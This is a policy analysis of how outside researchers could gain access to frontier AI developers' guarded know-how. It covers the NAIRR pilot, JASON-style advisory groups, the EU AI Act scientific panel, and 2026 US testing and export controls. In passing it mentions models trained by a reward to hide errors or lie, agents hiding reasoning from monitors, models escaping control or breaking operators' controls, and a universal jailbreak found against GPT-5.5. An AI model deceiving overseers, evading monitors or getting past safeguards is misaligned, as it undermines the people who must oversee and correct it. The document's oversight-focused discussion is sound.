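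Staff would decide small requests, for about $1,000 of computing, within two weeks, and peer panels would review larger ones every quarter. Researchers at big companies would get only limited access, for work in the public interest. In emergencies, the operating body's leaders could allocate 5–10% of the resources at their discretion. An AI access scheme could use a similar reserve after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, when outside investigators need computing power immediately.

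### What NSF built

NSF launched the NAIRR pilot on 24 January 2024, with parts for open research, secure research, software and teaching, as Taylor (2024) reported in *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's tasks include building a national portal, coordinating the suppliers and supporting users, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*. The award comes to $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force had budgeted for running the platform.

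In *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, Dahan (2026), who worked on the pilot and now helps lead the operations centre, explains how the pilot checks applicants. They submit a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers judge whether it fits the pilot's aims, the method is feasible, the team has the necessary experience and the team needs the resources it requests. Applicants get an answer within three months. Everyone on the team must work for an eligible organisation and be physically in the United States, but only a few resources require citizenship.

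None of the criteria concerns foreign ties or conflicts of interest. That omission is reasonable for lending out chips, but it would make the vetting far too weak for sharing a training recipe.

The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead the pilot's secure part, NAIRR Secure, which is still exploratory. The pilot is gathering examples of enclaves and privacy tools and working out what a permanent version would need, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide from Columbia University's computing department. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes a project in which Oak Ridge National Laboratory generated synthetic data to develop models that write cancer reports without breaching patients' privacy.

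### What developers contribute

NSF lists what each partner promised during the pilot:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude through its programming interface for 10 researchers working on climate change |
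| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, with access to models including OpenAI's |
| Meta | Collaboration on research into its Llama models, within their licences |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing |
| Allen Institute for AI | Open models, training data, and training and evaluation software |

Credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models give researchers the same kind of access as any paying customer, so they reveal almost none of the guarded know-how. Anthropic's ten places were for using Claude as a tool in climate research, not for studying it. Of the partners in the table, only the Allen Institute, a nonprofit, provides anything like a training recipe, and it already publishes its recipes for everyone.

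The Department of Energy's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* lists the department's datasets, which cover subjects such as materials, genomes, the atmosphere and nuclear physics. They are useful for applying AI to science, but they contain nothing about how frontier developers train their models.

Computing power does let outside researchers study a developer's methods indirectly. If a developer discloses that a certain kind of reward made its model hide errors, an academic with enough chips can train an open model with the same reward and see whether the effect recurs, how large it is and what removes it. But this only works once someone has disclosed the problem, and only at a modest scale. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The largest group of comparable chips on Dahan's list has 608, so repeating that run would occupy all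 of them for more than six months.

### Who chooses the researchers

One advantage of a public host is that a developer can't turn away its critics. Peer reviewers do most of the choosing in the pilot, but suppliers are still involved. After the reviewers score the proposals, a matching committee assigns resources to the successful ones, and Dahan says it includes a representative of every resource provider. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the other partners, apparently because the organisers expected that some researchers wouldn't want companies to read their plans.

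Dahan doesn't describe any power for a company to reject a proposal. But a company that donates credits can steer the work by restricting how the credits can be used, as Anthropic did. On a track called Deep Partnerships, Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in credits for "grand challenge" scientific problems in areas such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*.

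Donors are entitled to a say in which projects use their gifts, but a host for sensitive know-how would have to keep the company that provided it out of project selection and let it comment only on security. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act treats platforms in much the same way.

### What NAIRR Secure would need before it could hold know-how

Companies would first need a reason to deposit anything, because the task force's plan allowed them to contribute but did not require it. OpenAI withheld even the size of a training run from a friendly reviewer, so frontier developers seem unlikely to volunteer their grading code to a public computing centre.

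American pesticide law shows how a duty could work. A manufacturer that wants to sell a pesticide must give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety data. Since 1978 members of the public have been able to get the data if they affirm that they don't work for a company that sells pesticides abroad. The manufacturing process normally stays secret. Monsanto challenged the law, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The government may therefore owe compensation if it discloses data after promising to keep it confidential, but a company that submits data knowing the disclosure rules has no such claim.

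An AI law could follow the same order, setting the access rules first and then making deposit a condition of something developers want, such as government contracts. Without a law, a funder or government customer could require deposit by contract, but only from companies that signed. Safety data would be harder to separate from process information than with pesticides, because a grader that rewards lying is both evidence of a safety problem and part of the training process.

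The San Diego and Texas centres belong to state universities, the University of California and the University of Texas. Companies generally can't sue a state for damages in federal court unless it consents, so a developer whose recipe leaked from either centre might struggle to recover its loss. Both states also have public-records laws, and a judge might have to interpret their exemptions for trade secrets. Congress could settle both problems by having the federal government accept liability up to a cap and by explicitly exempting deposited material from disclosure.

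Security would have to be tighter for staff as well as users, because system administrators can often reach everything on a machine. San Diego already runs an environment for controlled medical data that meets NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information held by outside organisations (Bruch, 2026). The government has a stricter supplement, SP 800-172, for material that skilled state-backed hackers are likely to target. A recipe from a frontier developer would surely qualify. The few administrators with full access should also have clearances, or something close to them.

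The pilot publishes the name of every lead researcher and what they received. Doing the same for guarded know-how would also cause trouble, because it would show who is worth bribing. The host could instead publish each project's title and funding at the start and name the team when the work ends.

Finally, someone would have to check what researchers take out. CUIT's guide requires all project results to be "open and publishable", which can't be true of every result from a developer's training records. The task force's plan, however, provides for data use agreements that settle publication and ownership in advance. In an AI scheme, the agreement could include a complete list of what the host may remove. The host's staff should apply the list, because a developer that checked the results itself would regain the veto that the public host was supposed to take away. The developer could still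 point out any secret the staff had missed.

### Genesis and the British machines

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy runs it and is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers, datasets and models into one platform. The order calls for strict vetting of users, and for rules on classification, export control and trade secrets that outside collaborators must follow. The laboratories also have cleared staff and classified networks, because some of them design nuclear weapons.

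OpenAI has already trusted such a laboratory with a model. In 2025 it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three weapons laboratories. The scientists wanted to use the model and had not been asked to find out how OpenAI trained it. The arrangement suggests that theft isn't developers' only concern about public hosts, and that they will place valuable material with one if they gain an important customer by doing so. An independent examiner would not be an important customer.

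Genesis would therefore be a safer place than NAIRR for know-how, but probably a worse one for scrutiny. The department that would choose the researchers has orders to accelerate AI, and several frontier developers are its partners. A critic of those companies, or a foreign scientist, would have a better chance of getting access through NAIRR.

Britain's AI Research Resource is closer to NAIRR-Open. It consists mainly of two university supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, awards time on them to university and company researchers through open calls. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of the same type as the 608 on Dahan's list. It could repeat DeepSeek's run in about three weeks, so British academics could in principle test disclosed training problems at a scale that Americans on the pilot can't. The machines were built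 for open research, but the FRIDGE project has been adding secure enclaves intended for sensitive data such as patient records. The British platform gives researchers no more right to developers' secrets than the American one does.

### Is a public host worth the risk?

Unlike assessors inside a company, a public host could let several teams examine the same deposit, and one team could check another's result without negotiating a new contract. The host would keep the records even if the company fell out with its assessors. A researcher whose first paper embarrassed a developer could apply again, and the people judging her proposal would have no stake in refusing it.

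Theft is the most serious objection. The task force called AI research "a high-value target", and it was thinking of much less valuable material than several developers' recipes in one place. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of losing their recipe to a thief, and all five deposit a copy with a host that also has a 2% chance of a breach. The expected number of recipes stolen each year doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the thefts are independent, the chance of a thief getting all five in the same year rises from about one in 300 million to 2%. Giving each developer a separate enclave with its own administrators would make the theft of all five much less likely, but it would not reduce the expected number stolen.

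Methods improve so quickly that a recipe deposited after a year's delay would be worth much less to a thief. It would come too late to help decide whether to release the model it produced, but it could still show whether the developer's earlier assurances had been true. Developers who knew that outsiders would eventually check might also be more careful about what they claimed.

Funding is a more ordinary problem, and perhaps a harder one. The task force's plan averaged about $430 million a year, while a spending bill that the House passed included $30 million for NAIRR, according to MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes. Private donors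 aren't a dependable substitute, since the cloud computing from Nvidia, Amazon and Google was "on pause" by January 2026, according to Dahan's list.

A bill to make NAIRR permanent, the CREATE AI Act, has passed the House science committee. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* reports that the House version would rely on donations from agencies and industry instead of new appropriations. The Computing Research Association had already warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that private donations were unlikely to make up for a lack of federal money. Donations would also create a conflict of interest for an institution hosting guarded know-how, because it would depend on the companies whose records its users examine. It would also need security staff even in a bad budget year, when a classroom project could be postponed. Any deposit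 agreement would need money set aside from the start to return or destroy the material.

A public host looks most useful for large sets of records, such as scored training transcripts, monitoring logs and incident files. Many teams could learn from them, and a thief would gain less from them than from a training recipe. Short, valuable ideas should stay with the developer, where an embedded assessor can read them. The law would probably have to require developers to deposit even the records, and neither the task force's plan nor the pilot's terms contain such a requirement.

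## Advisory bodies on the JASON model

A government can also gather a group of outside scientists, ask them a hard technical question and show them the secrets they need to answer it. JASON, an American group, has worked this way since about 1960. It has no power to give orders, but its advice has helped to stop weapons programmes. The model would be hard to copy for AI, because the agencies that consult JASON usually hold the relevant secrets themselves and want an answer, while an AI group would need secrets from companies that may not have asked for its opinion.

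### How JASON works

*JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 scientists, mostly eminent academics, who all hold top-secret clearances. The group has since grown to about 70, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a May 2026 Pentagon notice copied on the contract database HigherGov. JASON's managers decide whom to invite, and no outsider appoints the managers. Members can stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. In 2011 more than half had served for over 14 years, long enough to remember what an agency had tried before.

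An agency brings JASON a question and funds the study. JASON's leaders then help the agency make the question specific and answerable from scientific principles. They would turn down a question about whether missile defence is wise, because JASON doesn't advise on policy, but early members did study whether a satellite could detect a missile launch by its infrared signature. Members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to debate the question and write a report for the agency. A contractor, currently the nonprofit MITRE, arranges travel, clearances and secure rooms and coordinates the final reports.

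According to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, JASON cost about $7 million a year in 2019 and produced 12 to 15 reports, or roughly $500,000 per report. In 2011, about 60% of the questions put to JASON came from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies, and the rest came from a changing set of other agencies.

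If 40 members all stayed for the full six weeks, they would put in 240 person-weeks, or 16 to 20 per report. METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring took six person-weeks, so a JASON study is substantial by the standards of AI assessment. But some members come for only part of the summer, and Finkbeiner describes attendance as the group's biggest challenge. Members earned $850 a day in 2004 and could have made ten times as much consulting for industry.

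Between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies are classified. JASON sees classified work as its niche, because reviewers outside the government can't check secret science, and the small circles of officials who work on it can lose touch with reality.

### What the advice has changed

JASON doesn't formally track what happens to its reports, and agencies prefer to discuss its influence only in general terms. The known cases are therefore ones somebody wanted to tell, and these are more likely to be successes.

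One JASON review concerned a proposed "hafnium bomb", which its backers said would give a weapon the size of a hand grenade the power of a small atomic bomb. Peter Zimmerman, a former State Department arms-control official, wrote in 2019 that he had paid JASON $20,000 to review the idea and that its scientists found fatal flaws. Congress soon ended the programme, which by his estimate saved at least tens of millions of dollars. Zimmerman was defending JASON when he wrote this, so he may have given it too much credit. Still, even a small chance of stopping such a programme would have been worth $20,000.

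JASON also found that an electric rail gun small enough for a tank would need too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon's research office ended the army's programme. In 1995 JASON concluded that the government could judge nuclear weapons reliable without testing them, which helped President Clinton to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Officials sometimes ask JASON for advice because their own advisers are too polite. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that the group was eager to attack technologies that would not work.

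Even good technical advice may not have the effect its advisers intended, as JASON's work during the Vietnam War shows. In 1966 JASON members looked for an alternative to bombing North Vietnam, which they thought had done little to reduce the North's ability to fight in the South. They proposed dropping mines and small sensors from aircraft to form a barrier across the routes that carried troops and supplies. The sensors would radio any movement to a computer centre, which would direct aircraft to attack. Defence secretary Robert McNamara adopted the idea, and the air force ran the sensor network in Laos into the early 1970s. Some estimates put the cost at about a billion dollars a year. The network did not stop the traffic, and the bombing of the North continued.

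In 1971 the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the war, revealed JASON's part in the barrier. The next year protesters occupied Columbia University's physics building, and protesters in Paris stopped Murray Gell-Mann, a JASON member and Nobel laureate, from lecturing there. The members had hoped to reduce the bombing, but they had no control over what the military did with their design and couldn't discuss it freely in public. An AI group could end up in a similar position if, for example, it designed a way to monitor dangerous AI agents and a government used the method to watch people.

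During the Vietnam War, a senior officer remarked within earshot of a JASON member that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to POGO. Several members then decided on their own to write a secret report arguing against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Seymour Deitchman, a defence analyst, said that as far as he knew, talk of using them stopped after that. The government declassified the 1967 report only in 2002.

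JASON published studies for the National Science Foundation in 2019 and 2024 on how to keep research from leaking to countries such as China. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, the 2024 report opposed labelling whole fields as risky. It recommended looking at each project when a scientist applies for a grant, and using milder measures, such as more frequent progress reports, before restricting access. It called controls on unclassified research "a rather blunt and ineffective tool". This position is close to NSDD-189, the 1985 policy that the government should either classify research or leave it open.

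In June 2024 the foundation announced a project-by-project review along these lines, starting with quantum research. The advice seems sensible, but most JASON members are academics, and broad controls would have made their own work harder, so they had an interest in openness even without bribes or pressure.

### Two funding crises

In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon agency that at the time handled JASON's contracts and supplied nearly half its money, told the group to admit three people DARPA had picked. JASON replied that the three didn't meet its standards, and DARPA ended its sponsorship. The Pentagon's research office then took over as sponsor.

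In 2019 the research office tried to end the arrangement. On 28 March, two days before the old contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new one and offered a contract for a single study instead, according to an official quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The old contract had let other agencies order their own studies, so one office's decision cut off all of JASON's customers. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reports that the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, told Congress she had asked her staff how the cancellation would affect her agency.

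The Pentagon said that ending the contract made "economic sense", although JASON cost about a hundred-thousandth of the Pentagon's budget. The NNSA stepped in on 25 April, partly because it had three JASON studies under way. It signed a $5 million deal in June and later extended it for up to a year, as Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports. Members of Congress from both parties also wrote to the Pentagon asking for a permanent solution.

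Congress then directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon still requested no money for it, so the House added $3 million for overheads, according to a December 2020 article by the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon opened the management contract to competition, and MITRE kept it.

That contract covered 2025 and was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In a notice that May, the Pentagon asked which organisations might want to manage JASON next, limiting the field to nonprofit-style research centres with close ties to universities or the government. HigherGov (2026) lists an order to MITRE worth up to $7,016,740 for the year from 1 March 2026, paid for by the Pentagon's research office, which dropped JASON in 2019. JASON therefore seems to have funding until the end of February 2027, whoever manages it.

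### Does choosing its own members keep it independent?

The Federation of American Scientists argues that officials can't fill JASON with political allies or unqualified people. Boards that officials appoint look more exposed to this. *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the air force secretary nominated 14 members of the Air Force's science board, several of whom had held senior posts at Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman. In November watchdog groups asked a judge to abolish a Pentagon committee on the future of warfare. *Nonprofits Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports their claim that officials had packed the committee with contractors who had conflicts of interest and with people who shared the officials' views.

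Members chosen by their colleagues have less reason to please officials. But agencies still decide which questions to ask, and they told Finkbeiner that they don't go to JASON unless they really want the answer. If five weapons programmes were unworkable and only one of the officials in charge wanted to know, the other four programmes would carry on even if JASON's advice was always right.

Choosing its own members also did little to protect JASON's funding, and it caused the 2002 quarrel. JASON survived the 2002 and 2019 crises because someone else in government valued its work, and in 2019 Congress also helped. Having several customers who could pay separately probably protected JASON more than self-selection did.

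Some evidence points the other way. The navy closed its appointed research advisory committee in 2019 after 73 years, and by February 2026 the Pentagon had merged its two main science boards into a new one (Edwards 2026, *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*). JASON outlasted them, but it both selects its own members and has many customers, so its survival can't show which of the two matters more.

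Self-selection narrows the range of people an advisory body brings in. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) reports that JASON's founders came from a small, close-knit circle of physicists and that about a third of the first members later won Nobel Prizes. By 2011 half the members were still physicists and only 10% were women. JASON had begun adding other kinds of scientists in the 1970s, after some acrimony, once DARPA's interests had spread to materials and computing. Pressure from customers therefore improved the group at least once, so not all outside influence on membership should be treated as a threat.

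The risk of a closed circle may be greater in AI, because many people who study loss of control already know one another and share assumptions about how likely it is. A group that began with sceptics could become just as uniform. As a compromise, members could choose most newcomers on merit, while an outside body fills perhaps a quarter of the places and can block anyone with an undisclosed conflict of interest.

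### Proposals for AI

Several proposed standing groups of AI scientists resemble JASON in some respects but have different purposes. Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests two processes. In one, governments and scientists working under the United Nations would produce broad reports on AI every few years, much like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the other, a separate body led mainly by independent scientists would assess the risks of the most advanced systems every year. The think tank worries that a scientist-led process inside the UN could water down the findings on risk and still lack the legitimacy that government participation brings.

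*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a UN panel with a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The UN has since set up a panel of 40 scientists, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 concluded that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). Governments can learn what is known from such reports, but a body that works mainly from published research can't check whether a particular company's monitors work.

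The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes greatly expanding the US government's existing AI testing centre and giving it its own secure computers and specialists. The centre would test models for catastrophic risks and give the president emergency assessments. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, roughly 10 to 20 times what JASON costs.

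A government testing centre and a small group of outside advisers could work together. The centre can run thousands of experiments, and the advisers can consider whether those experiments measure the right thing. A government that could fund only one would have to choose between its own capacity to test and the independence of advisers who have jobs elsewhere.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has come closest to giving outside AI scientists a formal route to company secrets. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio,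 a pioneer of modern AI.

Unlike JASON, the panel doesn't choose its members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires an open call and sets national quotas. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three experts if suitable people apply, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressed the Commission into the quotas. Zenner doubted that the smallest countries could each supply an expert on frontier AI, and wanted members who had tested companies' models as outsiders. The final list includes several such people, so the quotas don't seem to have kept them out.

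| | JASON | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 70, mostly academics | 60, mostly academics |
| Who chooses them | JASON's own managers | The Commission, within national quotas |
| Term | No fixed limit | Two years, renewable |
| Who sets the questions | Agencies that pay, and occasionally members | The AI Office and national authorities, though members can start work themselves |
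| Where secrets come from | Usually the agency that asks | Companies, if the AI Office agrees to request them |
| Public names | Only the chair and vice-chair in 2019 | All members, with declarations of interest |
| Reports | Half to three-quarters classified | Public, except for business secrets and the EU's strategic interests |

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU. Members who suspect, for example, that a model has learned to deceive its overseers can prepare an alert without being asked. If they need the developer's records, 20 of the 60 members have to support a request, and the AI Office has to agree that it is necessary and proportionate. Only the member leading the work and the contributors, normally two, may then see the records. Issuing the alert takes 31 votes, so normally at least 28 of those voting for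 it would not have seen the records. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it.

When most members of a panel can't see the evidence it votes on, the panel depends heavily on the few who can. Limiting access protects trade secrets, but before a vote the panel could randomly choose a few more members without conflicts of interest to check the evidence.

Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission can also examine a model to investigate risks across the EU, particularly after an alert, or to judge whether a company is obeying the Act when the information it already has is not enough. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can demand, including weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that employees have. The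 Commission may also order the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

On paper, this power goes beyond anything a developer has agreed to voluntarily. METR's team at Anthropic can't see model architecture, while the Commission could demand the weights and the code. Companies that refuse access risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the rules cover models that companies offer in the EU, so they may not apply to a model that a developer uses only in-house.

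The system is too new to judge on results. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, how well people can monitor them, and AI systems that improve AI. The Commission does not give the meeting's conclusions there.

### Adapting the model to company secrets

An AI group modelled on JASON would need a sponsor, and the 2019 crisis is a good argument for having more than one. A law could let several agencies and the legislature order studies under a shared contract that no single agency can cancel. It could also fund the group's overheads for five years at a time. This would be cheap, judging by the $3 million the House added for JASON. Congress already occasionally refuses to renew a nuclear programme's funding until JASON has reviewed the programme.

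Members should also control part of the agenda. If they could spend a quarter of their time on questions they choose, an agency that didn't want to know whether a developer's monitors work could not stop the group from asking. JASON members had that freedom when they wrote the 1967 report on nuclear weapons, and the EU panel has some of it.

Companies shouldn't pay for studies of themselves. A compulsory levy on all large developers would avoid most of the conflict of interest if the government collected it and companies had no say over the research questions.

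Getting the companies to answer is harder. JASON doesn't need legal powers when the agency asking the question can open its own files. An AI group would have to rely on a government body that can demand records, as the Commission can, or on conditions in government contracts. In the United States, the federal review of new models is still voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating when the questions became difficult.

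The group might want to know whether a developer's monitors would notice AI agents hiding their reasoning. It could ask the sponsor to demand the relevant code and logs, and the company could object only on narrow grounds, as platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act. Even then, the company may hand over thousands of pages with no explanation, or send lawyers instead of engineers. JASON's members learn a lot from long arguments with one another and with people who know the subject, so the group could first invite the company to send engineers and use formal demands only if that failed. Its report should say which approach it used.

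An advisory body can't exclude everyone who has worked with a developer, since that would remove many of the people who understand frontier training. The EU panel's rules bar experts from employment or contracts with an AI provider that could affect their independence. It is less clear whether an evaluation organization's contract with a developer counts against its staff. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, and Charlotte Stix, whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) listed under Apollo in February. Apollo has since agreed to assess OpenAI. Hobbhahn and Stix would not necessarily be biased, and Apollo's work gives them knowledge the panel needs, but neither should lead a panel study of OpenAI.

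The rules for evaluations are stricter in this respect. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff, ownership or resources. An AI group could bar members from studies of any company that had paid them or their employer in that period, or whose shares they held. Company staff could brief the members and leave before the members discussed the evidence. If ten members of a 40-person group had ties to one developer, the other 30 could still study it.

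JASON relies on members who enjoy the work enough to accept a tenth of what industry would pay, and the gap may be wider for AI specialists. A similar group for AI that pays badly may attract mostly people who are already committed to one side of the argument or who hope a developer will hire them later.

A single six-week session every summer would be too slow for AI. If questions arise at random through the year, one annual session means an average wait of six months before work begins. Four evenly spaced sessions would reduce this to six weeks, and the Pentagon's 2026 notice already requires at least four JASON meetings a year. Six weeks would still be too long to wait to test a model due for release next week. A small group of cleared members could be on call for urgent questions, such as what to do after AI agents break into another company. The full group could keep its long summer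 session for problems that need weeks of argument, such as whether a developer's safety tests measure what they are supposed to.

The group would also need firmer rules on publication than JASON has. Agencies can keep even unclassified JASON reports secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, DARPA refused a request in 2019 for one called "Counterspace", arguing that it was part of internal deliberations and contained export-controlled information. The Department of Agriculture withheld another unclassified study on similar grounds. The EU panel's exception for the Union's "strategic interests" could be applied just as broadly, since almost any finding about frontier AI might affect those interests.

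A better rule would require the group to write a public version of every report alongside the secret one, and to publish it on a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after the sponsor receives it. The sponsor's right to redact should have the same limits as a company's in an assessor's contract. The group should also publish its members' names and interests. This would help spies, but without it outsiders could not tell whether the scientists who cleared a company had worked for it a few months earlier.

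## Sharing with governments: does power spread or only move?

An advisory group that wants to see a company's records needs a government to demand them. The government then holds the secrets too, and gains ways to decide who else may see or use them. Sharing with the state might therefore let more people check frontier developers, or only move control from a few executives to a few officials.

### What governments see now

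The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its older partnerships with developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what someone who got past the safeguards could do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

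CAISI mostly gets access to models. The announcement mentions sharing information, but not training records or incident files, so CAISI can probably learn what a model can do much more easily than why it behaves as it does.

The public now learns less from this work because the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent head. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians or the industry could mute its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

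The centre still publishes guidance. On 16 October, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the last practice is for companies to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as they can. The government is currently less open about its own test results than it is asking companies to be about their incidents.

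Britain's AI Security Institute does publish findings. In spring 2026 it called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the model's safeguards whatever the request, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly verify the final version. The article gives no reason, so the cause may have been a lack of time rather than a refusal. Harrington and Vermeulen reported an earlier, clearer failure, in which developers didn't give the institute the promised access to unreleased models.

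Neither institute can make a company cooperate or delay a release. The EU's AI Office can demand far more under the rules for its scientific panel and evaluations, but it has barely begun to use those powers.

### The American controls of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gives the NSA the most important decision. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

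1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. A developer can't refuse the label, even if it declines to hand over its model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides through a benchmark "you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials choose whether to share them.

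There is a reasonable case for keeping the test secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry American officials most. Withholding the rest of the framework is much harder to justify. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order doesn't classify the framework, which is supposed to cover confidentiality, insider threats and the choice of trusted partners, among other things. But in August, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

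The scheme also has a large gap. The White House told developers that the scheme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models" across the commercial market.

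Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could control access without anyone volunteering, when its 12 June licensing letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the department's two legal grounds. One lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

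Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department told companies that letting a foreign customer use software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which the department would have little need for if it already had that power. The department had never required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down.

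On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, but kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The same day OpenAI confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a few organisations the government had vetted, though it didn't want this to become the long-term default, the risk consultancy RANE (2026) reports. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

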